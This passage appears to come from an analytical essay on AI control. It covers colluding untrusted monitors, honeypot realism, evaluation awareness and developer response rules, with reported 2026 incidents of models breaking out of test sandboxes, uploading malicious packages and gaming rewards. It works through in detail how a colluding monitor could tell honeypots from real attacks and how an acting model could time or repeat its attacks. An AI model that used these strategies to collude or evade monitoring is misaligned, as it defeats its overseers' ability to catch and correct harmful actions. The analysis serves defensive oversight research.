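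The most lopsided figures come from OpenAI. Digital Today reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.2 recognised the company's existing evaluations as tests with a probability of 99.72%, and mistook ordinary use for a test with a probability of about 5.38%. A monitor that told honeypots from attacks equally well, and flagged whatever it took for a test, would have an *f* of 0.28% and an *s* of 94.6%, a ratio of about 340. It would flag all 300 honeypots and pass all ten attacks about one time in four. If six missed honeypots were tolerated, it would succeed 58% of the time.

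OpenAI's old evaluations probably differed from ordinary use in many ways that a good honeypot would not, so these odds don't predict how well a monitor would recognize good honeypots. They do show that existing models can reach the required ratios if the tests are crude enough. OpenAI then tried Deployment Simulation, a method that aims to recreate real use. GPT-5.2 judged only 5.12% of these simulated cases to be tests, about the same rate as for real ones. A monitor that judged honeypots this way would have no selectivity. If it stayed silent on everything it thought was real, it would miss about 285 of the 300 honeypots.

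### What models mention and what they can detect

Other studies count how often a model says, without being asked, that it may be in a test. This is easier to observe than the ability to tell real attacks from honeypots, but it measures something different. Li and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They cite Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

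A model that mentions possible tests less often can still be better at identifying them when asked. In the AISI study, the preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, the Opus model was two to three percentage points more accurate in some settings. They recorded no unprompted mentions of testing from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning.

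Anthropic noticed something similar in Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage of its system card (the report that accompanies a new model), quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could still often distinguish them from real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that every model it examined separates the two internally at some layers. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests reveal.

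A developer who relies on a monitor's remarks would learn little if the monitor returns only a suspicion score. The developer could ask the monitor directly, but Li and colleagues treat the answers as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted only if the model answers honestly. They note that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models do. A colluding monitor would have a reason to understate its ability. The developer could instead question other models of similar strength, which at least have no stake in the result.

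### Fictional weapons that look fake

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) first interviewed nine airport screeners about the realism of the fictional weapons inserted into their X-ray images as tests. Most complained of weapons in impossible positions, such as one that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Some mentioned implausible scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would see it.

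The researchers then had 51 other screeners rate 600 such images from the airport where they worked, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. After a correction for the extra missed images in the sample, 24% of the images contained a visible flaw in the projection, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, and 34% had at least one of the two problems. Problems were much more common when the weapon lay among loose items in a tray (65% of images) than when it was in a bag or suitcase (8%). Images of cluttered bags were also more realistic, because it is often impossible to see which items in a crowded X-ray lie above others.

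A colluding monitor would gain little from being able to recognize a third of the honeypots as fake. Suppose a developer uses 300 honeypots, of which 34% are obvious fakes and 66% look exactly like attacks. The monitor can safely flag the 102 fakes, but if it lets through everything that looks realistic, it misses the other 198. Its *s* can be at most about 1.5 times its *f*. Even if only 30 of the 300 honeypots were realistic, a monitor that stayed silent on everything realistic would miss those 30 and fail. The developer therefore needs enough realistic honeypots to exceed the slack, and the effort spent writing obvious fakes is mostly wasted.

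The contrast between bags and trays is more worrying, because if nearly all the honeypots in one kind of work look fake, a realistic attack there stands out as genuine, even if the average honeypot elsewhere is convincing. An acting model with this information would attack in that kind of work. The developer therefore has to check realism, like miss rates, separately for each kind of work.

The ratings may be wrong in both directions. The screeners knew that every image contained a fictional item, and the researchers had taught them what flaws to look for, so they probably noticed more than they would at work. But Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that screeners can report only the flaws they are conscious of. Screeners also rarely see real bombs, so they have to infer what one would look like from laptops, food and other everyday objects. An AI monitor that is a copy of the acting model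 has a better basis for comparison, because it may be able to predict what the acting model would do.

### What realism can repair

Developers can do most about flaws in the setting. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting weapons into bags more often than onto loose items. They also describe a system that combines images of weapons and bags in advance, so that people can discard the unconvincing results. A developer can similarly plant a fake attack in a copy of the acting model's genuine work and review the result before using it. Most of the text then keeps the acting model's style, although the planted part may still stand out.

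The AISI study shows that such effort helps. Souly and colleagues found that the unmodified version of Petri, an open-source testing tool, often produced implausible tools and command results. They built their environment on Petri but made the simulation more convincing by reconstructing how Claude Code behaves from the requests it sends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new transcripts to be less like an evaluation than the original ones 74% of the time.

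The attack itself is harder to make realistic, because the developer has few real attacks to imitate. The developer can write the attacks it expects from a misaligned model, but the acting model may attack in another way. The monitor may then see an output that resembles none of the honeypots, and the likelihood ratio for that output can be enormous. Making the existing honeypots more convincing would not lower that ratio. The developer would have to add new kinds of honeypot, including some for attacks it considers unlikely.

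The developer can't easily find out whether its honeypots resemble real attacks. It can identify clumsy simulations by asking several models to compare its honeypots with genuine everyday outputs, as the AISI researchers did. But to estimate *L*(*x*) for attacks, it would need a sample of real ones. Even if it had recorded ten attacks and all of them looked like honeypots to every judge, a quarter of all attacks could still be unmistakable, because by the exact form of the rule of three, such a sample rules out only shares above 26%.

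## When one attack is enough or exposure costs little

The running example favours the developer by assuming that the acting model needs all ten of its attacks to get through, and that the colluding side loses something it values whenever the monitor misses a honeypot. But some kinds of harm require only one successful attack, and a developer may react mildly to a missed honeypot.

### One attack compared with ten

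Suppose the developer tolerates no misses in 300 honeypots, and the colluding monitor never overlooks a harmful output by accident. The monitor succeeds only if it lets every attack through and flags every honeypot. The earlier calculations fixed its chance of flagging all the honeypots at 95%, but it can do better by choosing the cut-off that maximizes its chance of doing both. The table shows that chance under the equal bell curves.

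| AUC | One attack | Ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.12% | practically zero |
| 0.90 | 8% | 0.00004% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 0.005% |
| 0.99 | 44% | 1.5% |

With one attack and an AUC of 0.99, a monitor using the best cut-off lets the attack through 54% of the time and has an 81% chance of flagging every honeypot. At that cut-off, ten attacks would all get through only about 0.2% of the time, so a monitor protecting ten attacks has to stay silent more often. Its best cut-off lets each attack through 75% of the time, so all ten get through 6% of the time, but its chance of flagging every honeypot falls to 25%.

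So the number of attacks matters a great deal to a monitor willing to gamble, but it hardly affects the ratio of *s* to *f* needed for near-certain success.

### Harm that needs a single success

An attacker has to succeed only once to delete a company's backups or copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server, and removing the monitor the next day doesn't undo either. Ruining a long research project, by contrast, might take many small falsifications, most of which would have to get past the monitor.

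An acting model that needs only one success can keep trying if being flagged has no consequences for it. Even with an honest monitor that misses 1% of attacks, it would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. The developer therefore has to ensure that exposure has serious consequences for the acting model as well as for the monitor.

The acting model also benefits from choosing when to attack. Suppose it can foresee how genuine an attack would look to the monitor, as a copy of the same model might, and picks the best of several independent opportunities. At an AUC of 0.90, its chance of success rises from 8% with one opportunity to 48% with ten and 93% with a hundred. These figures assume perfect foresight and bell curves that hold even for very unusual outputs. The gain would be smaller with poorer foresight, but an acting model that produces 10,000 outputs a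 day has many opportunities.

### More honeypots or less slack

At an AUC of 0.99, if the developer planted 3,000 honeypots instead of 300, the chance of getting ten attacks through would fall from 1.5% to 0.025%, but the chance of getting one through would only fall from 44% to 25%. Even with 30,000 honeypots, it would still be 12%.

Writing 3,000 honeypots takes a lot of work, and a developer who tolerated no misses on them would reject practically every honest monitor. To reject fewer, the developer can write 3,000 honeypots but use only the 300 most convincing. If the developer judges realism the way the monitor does, these 300 work as well as the full set, because the monitor would have recognised the other 2,700 as fakes anyway. This reduces the amount of testing but not the amount of writing, and it requires a good judge of realism.

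Adding more honeypots of familiar kinds also doesn't help against an attack that looks like none of them. OpenAI made a similar point about tests of the acting model when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Reducing the slack has a larger effect. The next table shows the chance that a monitor with no honest errors gets one attack through and stays within the limit.

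| Misses tolerated, of 300 | Honest monitors that pass | One attack succeeds, AUC 0.90 | One attack succeeds, AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 8% | 44% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% | 71% |
| 6 | 97% | 31% | 81% |

Lowering the limit from six misses to three makes the developer reject 35% of honest monitors instead of 3%. It cuts the colluding monitor's chance of success by about a third at an AUC of 0.90, but by much less at an AUC of 0.99.

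### Errors that come together

These calculations assume that the monitor's errors are independent. If it instead recognizes either all ten attacks as real or none of them, all ten succeed as often as a single attack would, which at an AUC of 0.99 is 44% of the time instead of 1.5%. If the 300 honeypots also amount to only 30 independent tests, the chance rises to 66%. But the colluding side then risks having all ten attacks flagged, because a monitor that mistakes one for a honeypot will mistake them all.

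Models with the same training may well make the same mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. A later Anthropic assessment describes four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that all attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target of the exercise. Four runs are a small sample, and all four received the same misleading clue. Still, the four decisions were not independent.

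A monitor can also repeat the acting model's mistake. In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were a simulation and uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic tested new monitors on records of the incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event caught the other incidents but missed this one, because they accepted the model's reasoning. They showed no sign of collusion, but they failed on the same output where the acting model had gone wrong.

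Shared training alone doesn't seem to account for this. Anthropic also showed individual command results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to take the results as evidence of a real system. A developer could therefore make the two models' errors more independent by hiding the acting model's reasoning from the monitor. But that would also hide useful evidence about the acting model's intentions, so the developer might prefer to run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't. A second monitor would add to the expense of monitoring, which is already high. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the cost of the company's own system at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors.

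### What a missed honeypot costs the colluding side

A missed honeypot deters collusion only if the developer acts on it, and staff may put it down to ordinary error. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer than they should have been. Although those reviewers dismissed warnings that a monitor had raised, people can also explain away a monitor's failure to raise one.

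If staff dismiss nine out of ten missed honeypots, 300 honeypots deter no better than 30 would. The chance of getting one attack through then rises from 8% to 23% at an AUC of 0.90, and from 44% to 66% at 0.99.

A developer can often reasonably dismiss a single miss. Suppose one monitor in ten colludes, honest monitors miss 1% of honeypots, and colluding ones miss 1.1%. One miss then raises the probability of collusion from 10% to only 10.9%. Few developers would stop work over such a small increase, and a developer who judges each miss separately may never stop.

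The developer may also retrain the monitor rather than remove it. In the invented payoffs used earlier, the colluding side lost five points for each missed honeypot. If retraining reduces that loss to one point, a monitor that flags nothing gains 400 points from the attacks and loses 300 on the honeypots. The net gain of 100 points is better than the three-point loss from not attacking at all, so the monitor no longer needs to recognise honeypots. This only works if the developer keeps retraining the monitor however many honeypots it misses. Removing it after a clear run of misses would restore most of the deterrent.

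Retraining can also make the monitor more selective. If the developer rewards it for flagging the honeypots it missed, it may learn to recognise honeypots instead of attacks. Anthropic dealt with a related problem when it added a monitor to its higher-risk training environments. It modified those environments so that training would not encourage the model to evade the monitor. A developer who retrains a monitor can keep some honeypots out of training and use them to check the result, but will need to write more of them.

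### Misses that come to light too late

An attack may also succeed before the developer notices anything. Suppose a monitor passes validation but flags nothing once it is in use. On its first day, the developer plants 50 honeypots at random times, and the acting model makes one attack, also at a random time. If the developer checks the honeypot results only at the end of the day, the attack always gets through. If the developer suspends the monitor at the first miss, the attack gets through only if it comes before all 50 honeypots, which happens about 2% of the time. An hour's delay between the miss and the suspension raises this to about 6%. The developer should therefore run a new monitor on honeypots for a while before relying on it to protect anything important.

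Developers have sometimes taken far longer than an hour to notice serious misbehaviour. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". US Rep. Greg Casar's office pointed out in a letter that an April incident at Anthropic went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It later found another incident, from January, after its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

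### How developers reacted in 2026

None of these incidents was a missed honeypot. They bear on the argument only as evidence of whether bad findings have consequences.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest training run until 28 August and delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, higher-risk training environments.

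OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found.

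At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

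So serious findings have had consequences, at considerable cost to the companies. But most of these reactions followed break-ins at other organisations or attempts to reach the internet, whereas a missed honeypot harms nobody and outsiders need never hear of it. The closest comparison is from February 2026, when Anthropic found during training that Claude Mythos Preview had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and changed the environments. No outsider had forced it to act, though discarding three days of training cost much less than withdrawing a model.

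A pause only delays collusion. If the monitor goes back to work unchanged after two weeks, it has lost about 4% of a year's opportunities to collude.

### Response rules fixed in advance

In economists' terms, a developer who decides what to do after each miss lacks commitment. Suppose an audit costs 10 and uncovering a fraud is worth 100. A principal who hasn't committed to auditing will pay for an audit only if it thinks the chance of fraud is above 10%. If the agent can bribe the auditor half the time, an audit uncovers only half the frauds, so the chance has to be above 20%. If the agent can always bribe the auditor, audits uncover nothing and the principal has no reason to pay for them. This example, with invented numbers, gives some intuition for Khalil and Lawarrée's result that an easily compromised auditor can be useless without commitment.

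In their model, the downside of collusion is the risk that someone will detect it later. A developer can raise that risk by keeping records and searching them again with better tools. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other incident as severe. A search on this scale uses a lot of computing power, and it deters only models that have something to lose from late discovery. If the model doing the searching might collude, the search also has the same problem as an untrusted monitor.

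Khalil and Lawarrée also use their model to justify reforms that penalise chief executives for audit fraud. A chief executive may gain from the fraud that the auditor conceals. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be to withdraw the acting model together with the monitor, but the developer would then lose the model that does the work.

A developer can commit to a response before it knows the result. For the most serious alerts in its research, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it applies to alerts that monitors raise, so a colluding monitor can avoid it by staying silent. Developers need a similar rule for missed honeypots.

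Such a rule shouldn't be too strict. With 50 honeypots a day, an honest monitor that misses 1% of them would miss about one every two days, so suspending it after each miss would keep interrupting its work. The developer could instead have a different monitor recheck the day's outputs after every miss, and suspend the first monitor only after nine misses in a week. An honest monitor would reach that limit about one week in a hundred, while a monitor that flagged nothing would reach it within hours. A selective monitor might never reach it, so the rule mainly restores the penalty for careless collusion.

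A company can also abandon its own rules. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In November it adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

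Rules are harder for a developer to drop when others enforce them. Lotz reports that Amodei wants legislation to cover testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. A developer bound by such legislation would be less free to ignore a harmless miss.

### A second barrier for irreversible harm

If one successful attack would cause lasting damage, the developer can stop relying on the monitor for that kind of action. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 daily outputs could delete backups or send data outside the company. People could review all 50 before they take effect, whatever score the monitor gave them. An attack among them would succeed only if the reviewers missed it. Random audits would examine a given hidden attack just 0.2% of the time, and possibly too late to stop it.

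These checks would use half the audit budget, and the acting model would have to wait for them. The developer would also need a fixed list of dangerous actions, since a colluding monitor could leave actions off any list it helped write. The checks would still miss harmful actions that nobody had thought to list.

Automatic blocking is faster. Anthropic built a classifier that stops a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic checked its new blocking monitors against the incidents, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour. OpenAI uses similar monitors for Astra as a backup in case the model's training fails. OpenAI warns users that these monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

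A second monitor adds little if it errs on the same outputs as the first. If each monitor misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but up to 10% do when they make the same mistakes. A barrier that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as a blocked network connection, is less likely to share a monitor's errors. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

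Isolation is expensive and can fail. OpenAI says its stricter requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches.
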